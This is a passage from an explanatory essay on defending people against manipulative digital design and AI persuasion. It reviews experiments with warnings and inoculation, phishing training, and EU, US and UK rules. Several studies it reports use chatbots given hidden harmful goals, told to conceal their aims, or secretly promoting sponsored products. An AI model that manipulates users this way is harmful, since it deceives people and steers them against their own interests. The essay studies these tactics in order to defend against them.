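Only the dismissible warning significantly reduced how often people followed the chatbot. In one task, the chatbot praised a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than its rival. Half of the people who got no help chose it, compared with 13% of those who got dismissible warnings. Each group had only 30 people, which is too few to rule out that the briefings also helped, or to show that a dismissible warning works better than one that requires a reply.

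Four in five participants flagged none of the chatbot's replies. The dismissible warning changed people's choices but did not lead them to flag more replies or report more manipulation afterwards. Participants who did better on a misinformation test flagged more replies but followed the chatbot about as often as the rest. Noticing manipulation and resisting it therefore seem to be partly separate. But flagging is a poor measure of noticing, because participants gained nothing by flagging a reply, especially when the warning had already appeared. Following the chatbot was also not always a mistake, since a suggestion that comes with a compliment can still be good.

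Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) gave people much more detail in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. They had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice on subjects such as managing money. The chatbot had a harmful hidden goal, such as encouraging risky financial decisions. After its third reply, about half of the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, tags marked the replies that used a manipulative tactic, and these participants could click to see the relevant phrase, how it might work on them and which hidden goal it might serve.

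Beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal on a 100-point scale without this help and 3.3 points with it, a 78% reduction. Yet 40.5% of the messages from people who saw the tags contained no pushback, and only 4.6% challenged the chatbot's motives, so some people evidently discounted the advice without arguing. Those who pushed back least tended to move furthest towards the chatbot's goal, though people who found its advice convincing would also have had less reason to object.

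The tags were unusually reliable because they came from a plan the chatbot wrote before each reply, which a real manipulator would not share. When Smith and colleagues had a language model look for tactics in the text alone, its agreement with human judges was close to chance, and the judges agreed only moderately with each other. The researchers also did not test the opening notice separately, so it may account for much of the effect.

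### Short warnings

A warning can work without any tags. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a chatbot that was trying to change their minds. Some first read a few sentences explaining that language models can sound confident without being balanced and that someone can instruct them to persuade or manipulate. The warnings reduced opinion change by 48.1% (95% interval: 36.8% to 59.5%).

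The reduction was about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which side the chatbot would take had no detectable effect beyond that of the general warning. Trust in AI as a whole did not fall significantly.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found a similar reduction among 1,500 British adults. Their chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points when people saw no notice and by 13.1 points when a label told them it was an AI, which EU law now requires providers to make clear. When the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim, opinions moved by only 6.3 points. The simple label probably failed because at least 98% of every group, including those who saw no notice, knew they were talking to an AI.

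Participants in both studies read the warning shortly before a single conversation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research showing that people pay less attention to security warnings as they see more of them, so a notice on every chatbot might soon lose much of its effect.

### Do warnings also weaken accurate arguments?

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told their chatbot to persuade with facts and evidence, so their notice must have weakened some factual arguments. They did not check how many of the facts were true. In one experiment, Orchinik and Rand randomly assigned the chatbot to use either facts or emotional appeals. The effect of their warning did not vary significantly across their comparisons, but they did not separately test persuasion that was accurate or socially useful.

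*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes a lesson in which people play the part of a language model in training. This made them harder for AI to persuade, but according to the paper, the lesson may also weaken useful persuasion, such as encouragement to exercise.

If a warning weakens all arguments equally, its value depends on how often the chatbot misleads people. Suppose every conversation moves a person's belief by 12 points, either towards the truth or away from it, and a warning halves the movement. If a share q of the conversations mislead people, the average benefit is

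6q − 6(1 − q) = 12q − 6 points.

Warning people about a chatbot has a net benefit only when more than half of its conversations mislead them. A warning is therefore easy to justify for a chatbot with a hidden harmful goal. If the chatbot mostly gives accurate answers, the same warning could do more harm than good, for example by making it harder for the chatbot to talk someone out of a conspiracy theory.

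### Teaching people the tricks in advance

In 1961 the psychologist William McGuire compared preparing people to resist persuasion to vaccinating them. In psychological inoculation, people see a weakened version of an argument or trick so that they can resist the full version later. Smith and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Banas and Rains that put the average effect on resistance at about d = 0.35 to 0.43.

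The best-known field experiment used 90-second YouTube advertisements about manipulation tricks such as scapegoating and false choices. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) reports that the advertisements reached about 5.4 million users. Roozenbeek and colleagues, who ran the experiment, found in 2022 that people who had seen an advertisement recognised the trick in a one-question quiz about 5 percentage points more often than people who had not. The quiz did not measure whether viewers were harder to persuade.

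Researchers disagree about whether such lessons improve people's judgement or only make them more suspicious. To separate the two, they use a measure of discrimination:

d′ = z(share of false headlines rejected) − z(share of true headlines rejected).

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. The table gives invented results for one group before a lesson and for two possible outcomes after it.

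| Group | Rejects false headlines | Rejects true headlines | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 70% | 30% | 1.05 |
| More suspicious | 80% | 42% | 1.04 |
| Better at discriminating | 80% | 20% | 1.68 |

A test with only false headlines would give both outcomes the same score. But if 50 of every 1,000 headlines are false, the extra suspicion leads people to reject 5 more false headlines and 114 more true ones.

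Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* describes a dispute over whether psychological inoculation helps people tell misinformation from reliable information or only makes them more suspicious. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham concluded that it only made people more suspicious, and a second study with its own data found the same. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) then reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. They found that inoculation games and videos made people better at telling the two apart without making them more suspicious overall. This is the largest body of evidence, but the team includes leading proponents of inoculation, and Stafford notes that the experiments were their own.

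The newest work gives some support to both sides. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) reports this effect from a briefing on common tactics. But Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies by Pennycook and colleagues, with 7,286 participants, in which a lesson on emotional manipulation helped people identify the tactic but not tell true from false. The lesson improved their judgement of truth only when the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy. This makes sense, because a story's emotional tone is not a reliable guide to whether it is true. Lessons on manipulation probably improve people's ability to tell true from false somewhat, but how much depends on the lesson and the test.

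*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with an AI reduced people's false beliefs but did not leave them with a lasting ability to judge new claims.

### Phishing training at work

Studies of workplace training test whether lessons help people who are busy with something else. Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested this in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* by sending simulated phishing emails to hospital employees. Employees in four groups saw a lesson whenever they clicked a link in one of the emails, while the control group saw only an error page.

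The training groups' average click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower. With that reduction, an email that would have fooled 100 out of 1,000 untrained employees would still fool about 83 after training, and an attacker may need to fool only one.

Only employees who clicked saw a lesson, so the average probably understates the effect on those who saw one. But most of them paid it little attention. More than half of the lessons ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. People who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on later emails than those who saw one but did not finish it. They may have been more careful to begin with, although finishing a lesson without interactive exercises was not associated with fewer later clicks.

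Two other workplace studies were no more encouraging. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), half of the participants saw a lesson after clicking and half did not. In the group with lessons, 801 people clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the other group. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), as described by Ho and colleagues, emails that only warned of consequences for future failures worked as well as training. Much of a lesson's benefit may therefore come from the reminder it provides.

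What people learn also fades. Ho and colleagues cite research in which improvements on security quizzes disappeared after four or five months, and one study in which they lasted only a month. At the hospital system, employees who had recently taken the compulsory annual security course clicked about as often as those who had taken it long before. Smith and colleagues say it is still unclear how long a single inoculation lasts.

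### Protections that need less effort

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared disclosure with removing the pressure. In the study, 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book to receive from a large catalogue. A random fifth of the books were "sponsored", so about 20% of participants would have picked one by chance. The last column gives participants' average score for identifying the promoted books, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

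| How the shop promoted the books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot persuaded subtly | 40.7% | 9.5% |
| Chatbot persuaded, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot persuaded openly, without labels | 61.2% | 17.9% |

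The warning and labels roughly doubled the score for identifying the promotion but lowered sales of sponsored books by only 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Removing the chatbot's sales talk lowered those sales by 34.4 points, although hardly anybody noticed that the chatbot still listed sponsored books first.

Warnings may have worked better in the political experiments because people could fall back on an opinion they already held. A shopper who distrusts the chatbot still has to find another book, and may see nothing wrong with the sponsored one. Noticing the promotion did not make many shoppers want to resist it.

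Delay helps only if people use the extra time. White and colleagues found that defaults had little or no effect on slower decisions. But the compulsory reply in *AI Watchdog* had no clear benefit, and neither did the confirmation step that Bogliacino and colleagues added to their subscription experiment. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a more successful design from computer security, a screen that drew attention to a risk and temporarily blocked the action. It made people two to three times more likely to make an informed decision. A delay on a bank transfer could give a fraud victim time to ring the bank, but it won't help if she spends that time on the phone to the fraudster.

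Software can also act for the user. With a browser that answers every cookie banner according to one stored preference, the user has to decide only once. An AI agent that shops or cancels subscriptions could do much more, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite experiments in which dark patterns manipulated such agents too. It also matters whose interests an agent serves, since Salvi and colleagues' chatbot looked like a shopping assistant but worked for the seller.

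Warnings, labels and lessons require people to read them, remember them and act on them at the right moment, so they are likely to fail people who are tired, hurried or already convinced. A filter that stops a phishing email protects even people who would have clicked, and a shop that drops its sales pitch protects even people the pitch would have persuaded. A personal agent takes less effort than a warning but more than a filter, since the user has to choose it well once and check on it occasionally.

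Software that reads every conversation to protect people could also reveal who is easiest to steer. In *AI Watchdog*, participants who trusted AI more followed the chatbot more often and reported less manipulation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues therefore argue that the software should run on the user's device and that independent auditors should check it.

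## Rules for the design and regulation of systems that shape choices

A shop that drops an effective sales pitch protects its customers but loses sales. Most companies will therefore drop one only if the law requires it, or if angry customers cost them more than the pitch earns. Lawmakers can choose among several kinds of rule, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

### European law in force

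The EU has regulated unfair selling since 2005 through the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. Under its general test, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort the economic behaviour of the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. The directive also lists practices that are always unfair, including falsely claiming that an offer will last only a short time. The newspaper's countdown clock is therefore already illegal in the EU.

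The pre-ticked annual plan is harder to challenge. It is not on the list, so an authority would have to use the general test. The average-consumer standard fits such designs badly, because an observant visitor will see the tick and only a minority pay by mistake. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice made the standard more realistic by accepting that cognitive biases can impair the average consumer's decisions. The European consumer organisation BEUC wants to go further, and its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) calls for a definition that reflects every consumer's potential vulnerability online.

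Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions, including decisions unrelated to buying. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly because its paid blue tick misled users about which accounts it had verified. Article 25 applies only to platforms such as marketplaces and social networks, so it does not cover a newspaper's sign-up page. It also excludes practices that consumer law or data protection law already covers.

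Article 5 of the AI Act has banned some manipulation by AI systems since February 2025. The ban applies only if a system meets four conditions:

1. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. It appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision.
3. It leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. It causes significant harm to a person or group, or is reasonably likely to.

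A parallel ban covers AI systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It has the same harm threshold.

### A small harm to millions of people

Suppose a publisher's chatbot falsely tells subscribers who try to cancel that they will lose every article they have saved. Ten million people get this message, and 1% of them keep paying €8 a month for three more months than they wanted. These 100,000 people lose €24 each, or €2.4 million in total.

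The chatbot seems to meet the first three conditions, but the fourth depends on whether the losses are added together. Losing €24 is not significant harm for most people, but a combined loss of €2.4 million might be significant harm to a group. The preamble to the AI Act mentions harms that accumulate over time, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines list scale among the factors to consider. Neither says plainly that many small losses to different people add up to one significant harm.

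Article 5 fits elections even less well. The preamble describes significant harm mainly as damage to health or finances, but an AI system could change the result of a close election by moving a tenth of a percent of votes, without costing any voter money. The second condition is also hard to prove from an average effect. A one-point change could mean that the system badly misled one person in a hundred, or that it slightly swayed a great many people, a few of whom were already close to changing their minds.

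Consumer law does not require significant harm. For the €24 subscriber it is the more useful of the two laws.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the 2005 directive with the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation that would apply directly in every member state instead of through 27 national laws. The Commission had evaluated the old rules, which predate influencer marketing, personalisation and in-app purchases, and found them still necessary but with gaps and legal uncertainties. The consumer-law scholars Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, call the Act's title a misnomer because the new rules would cover shops and doorstep sellers as well as websites.

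The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must still take positions on it and can change it. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a commentary on the proposal's articles, companies would have 12 months to comply after it enters into force, which is a short time to redesign so many interfaces.

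Article 10 would prohibit any trader from running an online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The ban resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act but is not limited to platforms, so it would cover the newspaper.

The digital-rights adviser Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) reports in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the Commission's impact assessment puts the harm to consumers that the measures could prevent at an estimated €13.7 billion a year. That is about €30 for each of the EU's 450 million consumers. The estimate includes the value of lost time, so it depends partly on how consumers' time is valued.

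### How the kinds of rule compare

Few experiments have tested laws directly, but many have tested the changes that a law might require. The table gives the closest evidence for each kind of rule. The studies measured different things, so the table shows only roughly which rules have strong support.

| Rule | Closest evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban hidden refusal buttons | Cookie banners on assigned sites | Rejections rise from about 6% to 24% |
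| Show the full price first | StubHub tickets | Spending falls by about 17% |
| Change the default | American retirement plans | Enrolment rises from 50% to 86% |
| Label promoted products | Chatbot selling e-books | Sponsored choices fall from 61% to 56%, which could be chance |
| Make people confirm their choice | Subscription experiment | Inconsistent choices fall by 0.3 to 2.5 points, which could be chance |
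| Limit targeting | Political advertisements | Removes a modest advantage in some campaigns and none in others |

The first three rules, which work even on people who pay no attention, have much stronger support than labels and confirmation steps.

### Banning named designs

The proposal would add ten deceptive designs to the blacklist of practices that are always unfair. Domínguez de Olazábal writes that they include fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and deliberately complicated ways of refusing. According to the EUbusiness summary *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026), the Commission also gives the example of false claims that a product has almost sold out. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) reports that a leaked draft also targeted free trials that quietly become paid subscriptions.

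The experiments on dark patterns give more support for banning the practice of making refusal complicated than for banning false urgency. A ban on false urgency is still easy to defend, because honest sellers lose nothing by it and it requires no proof that the lie worked.

A blacklist makes cases simpler because the authority has to show only that the company used the design. Under a general test, it must also argue about professional diligence and the average consumer. Domínguez de Olazábal says that existing law often prohibits deceptive design already, but that complex case-by-case assessments have not stopped it from spreading. By contrast, three European retail associations say in a statement in EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) that the existing rules are largely adequate against dark patterns and that authorities should enforce them better. *The new EU Digital Fairness Act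 needs teeth* (Goutbeek, 2025) reports that Apple, Google and TikTok made a similar argument in the public consultation.

The retailers are right that a new rule will achieve little if nobody enforces it, but a blacklist makes enforcement easier. It should also be one of the cheaper parts of the proposal for a company that does not use the ten designs. The retailers' complaint about costs applies more strongly to the many other new duties.

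Any fixed list also goes out of date. A list of buttons and banners written in 2015 would have missed a companion chatbot that asks "Leaving already?" The Commission could therefore add or change blacklisted designs by a delegated act, which is faster than passing a new law. Sibony and colleagues welcome this power but want it to cover the whole list of unfair practices, since offline tricks change too. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the power is likely to be disputed as too broad, because the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature, and a new outright ban may count as an essential element. Until a new design is listed, the general ban in Article 10 would cover it, but cases would take longer.

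### Equal effort for opposite choices

A rule of equal effort requires that leaving be as easy as joining, or refusing as easy as accepting. A regulator can apply it without knowing which choice is better. Since 2022, Germany has required websites that sell subscriptions to have a cancellation button.

The largest case so far concerned Amazon Prime, a subscription that includes faster delivery. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Amazon of enrolling people without their consent and obstructing those who wanted to cancel. The FTC said that cancelling online had involved four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, and that Amazon internally called the process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, without admitting wrongdoing.

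The refunds were for about 35 million customers and averaged about $43 each. As with the invented chatbot, small harms to individuals added up to a large total. American law did not require the FTC to show that any single customer had suffered badly. The settlement also requires Amazon to let people cancel Prime by the method they used to sign up, and to offer a clear button for declining it. A button like "No, I don't want Free Shipping" is no longer acceptable.

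A general American rule has been harder to establish. In 2024 the FTC adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule for subscriptions of all kinds. A federal appeals court struck it down on procedural grounds in July 2025, days before its main provisions were due to take effect. The FTC had skipped a preliminary economic analysis that the law requires for rules with large costs. The FTC began the rule-making process again in early 2026. It can still bring individual cases under a 2010 statute that requires "simple mechanisms" for stopping recurring charges, as it did against Amazon.

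Making cancellation as easy as signing up does little for people who have forgotten a subscription, because they will not look for the cancellation button. A reminder before each renewal, or a subscription that ends after long disuse, would help them more. The subscription rules in the UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act of 2024 require both reminders and easy cancellation, though the government postponed their start from the spring of 2026.

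### Who sets the default

Defaults strongly influence people at the moment of choice, although their long-run effects on saving turned out much smaller than their effects on enrolment. In the European proposal, the main dispute over defaults concerns addictive design. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), this term appears for the first time in the operative provisions of EU legislation in the Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act, a separate proposal on children's safety online.

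Article 17 covers features such as autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks that reward daily use, and certain interactions with AI. It mostly requires companies to let people turn them off. The impact assessment rejected switching such features off by default for everyone, partly because this might disrupt business models and the consumer's experience. Domínguez de Olazábal objects that users are left to turn the features off themselves, and notes that 58% of consultation respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in. This figure is weak evidence of what most users want, because people who answer such consultations are not a random sample and the figure excludes those who opposed action.

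The better default depends on how many users each setting suits and how much harm the wrong setting does them. Suppose 70% of users want autoplay, 30% would be better off without it, and one in five people with the wrong setting changes it. If autoplay is on by default, 24% of users are left with a feature they would be better off without. If it is off, 56% go without a feature they want. Off is therefore the better default only if unwanted autoplay does each person at least 2.3 times as much harm as missing it.

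But people who like autoplay will notice after every episode that it's off, while somebody who loses an hour's sleep to it may never open the settings. If four in five of the people who want autoplay turn it back on, only 14% of all users want it and don't have it, and turning it off by default leaves fewer people with the wrong setting. A company could randomise the default and find out within a week which assumption is right.

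A service could also avoid choosing for people by setting no default, as in one version of the organ-donation experiment, and instead asking each user once and remembering the answer. It should not ask on every visit. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, warns that one of the proposal's rules could become the new cookie banner. The cookie study suggests that a single choice in the browser could prevent this, because users gained far more from it than from any improvement to the banners. One switch on the phone for all apps would have the same advantage.

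The proposal is stricter for children. Games aimed at minors, or known to be played by them, would have to disable virtual currencies for minors until a parent approves. The proposal would also ban loot boxes for minors, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*. Loot boxes are purchases whose contents the buyer learns only after paying.

### Disclosure

Disclosure rules cost companies the least and are often the weakest. The proposal would make influencers mark each paid post as an "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration". The label helps people who would otherwise have mistaken the praise for a friend's advice. It will do less for followers who already know the influencer is selling something, just as a label did not help people who already knew they were talking to an AI.

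The evidence is stronger for disclosing prices before the buyer has chosen. Since May 2025, an FTC rule has required sellers of live-event tickets and short-term lodging to show the total price from the start. The British Act requires advertised prices to include compulsory fees.

Since April 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to decide that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without first going to court. It opened its first eight cases under these powers in November 2025, including investigations of compulsory fees at the ticket resale sites viagogo and StubHub UK. In other cases, it is investigating whether home-goods retailers ended limited-time sales on time and whether they automatically signed customers up for extras.

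The European proposal applies the same idea to two newer kinds of price. Games that price items in virtual coins would have to show the cost in real money. Sellers of concert tickets whose prices change with demand would have to show people in an online queue both the current price and the highest possible one. Fans could then decide whether to stay in the queue before spending hours in it.

### Cooling-off periods

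EU consumers generally have 14 days to withdraw from a contract they made online, and since June 2026 traders have had to provide a withdrawal button. This helps people who buy in a hurry and soon regret it, but does much less for those who haven't noticed the purchase. In Einav and colleagues' model, customers had about an 18% chance of noticing a subscription each month. At that rate, only 9% of those with an unwanted subscription would notice it within 14 days, though attention is probably higher just after signing up.

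The withdrawal period for a subscription would protect more people if it began when the customer first pays. If a 14-day period begins at sign-up, a customer on a month-long free trial can lose the right to withdraw before seeing the first bill.

With fraud, the delay has to come before the payment, because the money often can't be recovered afterwards. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for an extra 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. This gives the bank time to investigate, so stopping the fraud does not depend entirely on the victim having second thoughts.

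### Limits on targeting

Article 12 of the proposal would prohibit advertising based on profiling when the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the person is a minor, or when the advertising uses sensitive data such as health or religion. Article 13 would restrict personalised prices that are likely to harm minors or vulnerable people. Traders would not have to collect more data to identify these people. This protects privacy, but it also makes the rules less likely to apply to a company that avoids learning its customers' ages.

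The evidence on persuasion gives only modest support to limits on targeting, because a targeted message often does little better than the best single one. The case for limits is stronger for software that learns from people's responses. Such software may detect that a certain offer sells well at three in the morning, even though nobody decided to target people who can't sleep. A rule about what the trader knows will not cover this. The impact assessment's preferred option included a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that Article 12 leaves it out.

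Limits on targeting can also have larger effects than lawmakers intended. An EU regulation that has applied since October 2025 allows political advertisers to target people using personal data only under strict conditions. Google and Meta responded by ending all political advertising on their platforms in the EU. The American experiment in which Meta removed political advertisements for six weeks gives little reason to expect a large change in what voters know or whether they vote. But new parties may lose a cheap way to become known, an effect the experiment did not test.

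Lawmakers also have to decide who counts as vulnerable. The 2005 directive refers to infirmity, age and credulity. The proposal adds "any specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair a consumer's judgement. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances. This fits the evidence that the situation matters a great deal, and that there is little sign of a general trait of gullibility. Domínguez de Olazábal mentions that exhaustion, loneliness and financial pressure can change how people respond. Whether the new wording covers these states depends on how grave a circumstance must be. A shop's software can exploit both a recent bereavement and a bad night's sleep, but the wording probably covers only the bereavement.

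### Testing a cancellation page

Companies already run experiments to find out which web page earns the most. The same experiments can show whether a page harms people, if the company measures more than revenue. For example, a newspaper could test a new cancellation page that offers a discount, asks for a reason and puts the "cancel" button at the bottom.

The newspaper should compare the new page with a neutral page that has an equally visible button for each choice and no sales talk. Comparing it with the old page is a mistake, because a page with three obstacles looks good beside a page with five. The newspaper randomly sends 2,200 people who click "cancel my subscription" to each version and checks on them 60 days later. The results here are invented.

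| After 60 days | Neutral page | New page |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription ended | 80% | 70% |
| Still paying and reading | 14% | 17% |
| Still paying but not reading | 6% | 13% |

The new page keeps ten more customers in every hundred, which makes it a success by revenue alone. Only three of the ten read the newspaper, and they may have been glad of the discount. The other seven pay for a newspaper they do not open (95% interval about 5 to 9).

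The newspaper should decide before the test what result will stop the release. A sensible rule is to release the page only if the whole 95% interval for the rise in idle payers lies below 2 percentage points. With 2,200 people per group, a harmless page has about an 80% chance of passing. The more usual rule, which is to release a page unless the test finds a significant harm, gives the newspaper a reason to run small tests, because they are less likely to detect harm. With 100 people per group, even a rise of 7 points would not be significant, so the page would be released.

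The limit of 2 percentage points is a value judgement. If 100,000 people open the page in a year, the limit allows up to 2,000 extra idle payers. Each would lose £36, the cost of four and a half unwanted payments, for a total of £72,000. A publisher that finds this too much can choose a lower limit, but halving it requires four times as many people in the test.

Paying for an unread subscription is an imperfect sign of harm, because some people keep one to support journalism or because they mean to start reading again. The newspaper should also ask a random sample of readers the next day whether their subscription is still running. Anyone who wrongly believes they cancelled has misunderstood the page, and counting these mistakes does not require anyone to decide what is good for the reader. If the mistakes are clearly more common than with the neutral page, the newspaper should stop the release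 regardless of the other results.

Testing has to continue after release. The newspaper could leave 5% of people on the neutral page to see whether the gap grows as designers or learning software adjust the other version. Continued testing is even more important for a chatbot, because it can say something different to each person. An average can hide the manipulation of a few users, as it would have in Williams and colleagues' simulation, so a tester should also look at the worst-affected conversations. The tester should look at what people did as well as what they said they believed.

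The Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to assess certain systemic risks every year, and before they release features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. But an assessment can be a written argument, which is easier to slant in the company's favour than the results of a randomised comparison. Regulators could ask companies to keep the results of the randomised tests they already run and hand them over in an investigation. A company might then stop measuring harm, so regulators would have to count missing measurements against the company.

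### Penalties large enough to matter

Under the proposal and a companion reform of enforcement, the Commission itself could investigate large cross-border cases and impose fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. It can do this only if the rules apply directly, which is a main reason for replacing the directive with a regulation. In cases that national authorities coordinate, the maximum fine they can impose would remain at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. Companies from outside the EU would have to appoint a legal representative in the EU. This meets one of the demands of retailers, who complain that foreign competitors ignore the rules.

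A maximum of 6% sounds severe, but dark patterns can be very profitable. A fine deters a company only if

chance of being caught × (fine + refunds) > profit from the design.

Suppose a design earns a company 3% of turnover a year for three years, and the company then has an even chance of being caught and fined 6% of turnover. The expected fine is 3% of turnover, while the profit is 9%. If the company also had to refund the 9%, the expected cost would rise to 7.5%, still less than the profit. Deterring the company would require a higher chance of detection or earlier detection. The four German legal and media researchers quoted in Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026), *Digitalregeln*, also see the Act as a useful adaptation, provided that authorities enforce it consistently.

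### When regulators steer

Critics of such rules point out that regulators steer people too. An official who orders autoplay off by default is making a choice for millions of people. Officials have their own habits and blind spots, and they know less about the users than the company does. Regulation can also have unintended effects, as when European privacy rules led to billions of small interruptions from cookie banners.

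The objection that regulation favours particular choices is stronger against some rules than others. A mandatory default favours one choice, but a rule that all options must take equal effort to choose does not, and a ban on false countdown timers only removes a lie. A regulator who is unsure what people want should therefore start by banning lies and removing obstacles, and set defaults where tests show that most people would choose the same thing or that mistakes in one direction are much more harmful.

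It is also hard to say when a person is worse off. Somebody who watched four episodes instead of one may regret it in the morning and do it again the next night, and neither judgement is obviously the real one. In Bogliacino and colleagues' experiment, more than a third of people contradicted their own earlier answers on a page without tricks. The proposal faces this difficulty when it treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision, because that extends consumer law to cases where nobody bought anything. Domínguez de Olazábal replies that people can enjoy a service without wanting a company to keep testing how to hold their attention. That is true, but it does not help a regulator decide how many episodes are too many. False beliefs and failed attempts to leave are much firmer grounds for a ban, because the harm can be judged against the user's own aim.

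Bans on dark patterns can also prohibit honest persuasion. A hotel that truthfully says it has two rooms left pressures the guest but also gives her useful information. The risk depends largely on how broadly the law defines a dark pattern. Mathur and colleagues found dark patterns on about 11% of shopping sites, while BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* cites a Commission study that found at least one on 97% of the most popular websites and apps. The two studies examined different sites, but a definition that covers nearly every popular service probably includes some designs that do little harm.

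The AI Act's preamble states that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. Article 10 of the new proposal is broader. It also covers an interface that deceives nobody but "materially distorts" behaviour, and a good advertisement changes behaviour too. The newspaper's correct statement that twelve monthly payments come to £96 should be safe under any sensible reading. A single discount offer on the cancellation page should also be safe, because the blacklist concerns repeated attempts to reverse a decision. The retail associations see a more immediate risk in the proposal's rules on price comparisons, which they call highly restrictive and harmful to legitimate business models. If a shop stops showing an accurate comparison for fear of breaking the rules, customers lose the kind of influence on their choices that helps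 them most.
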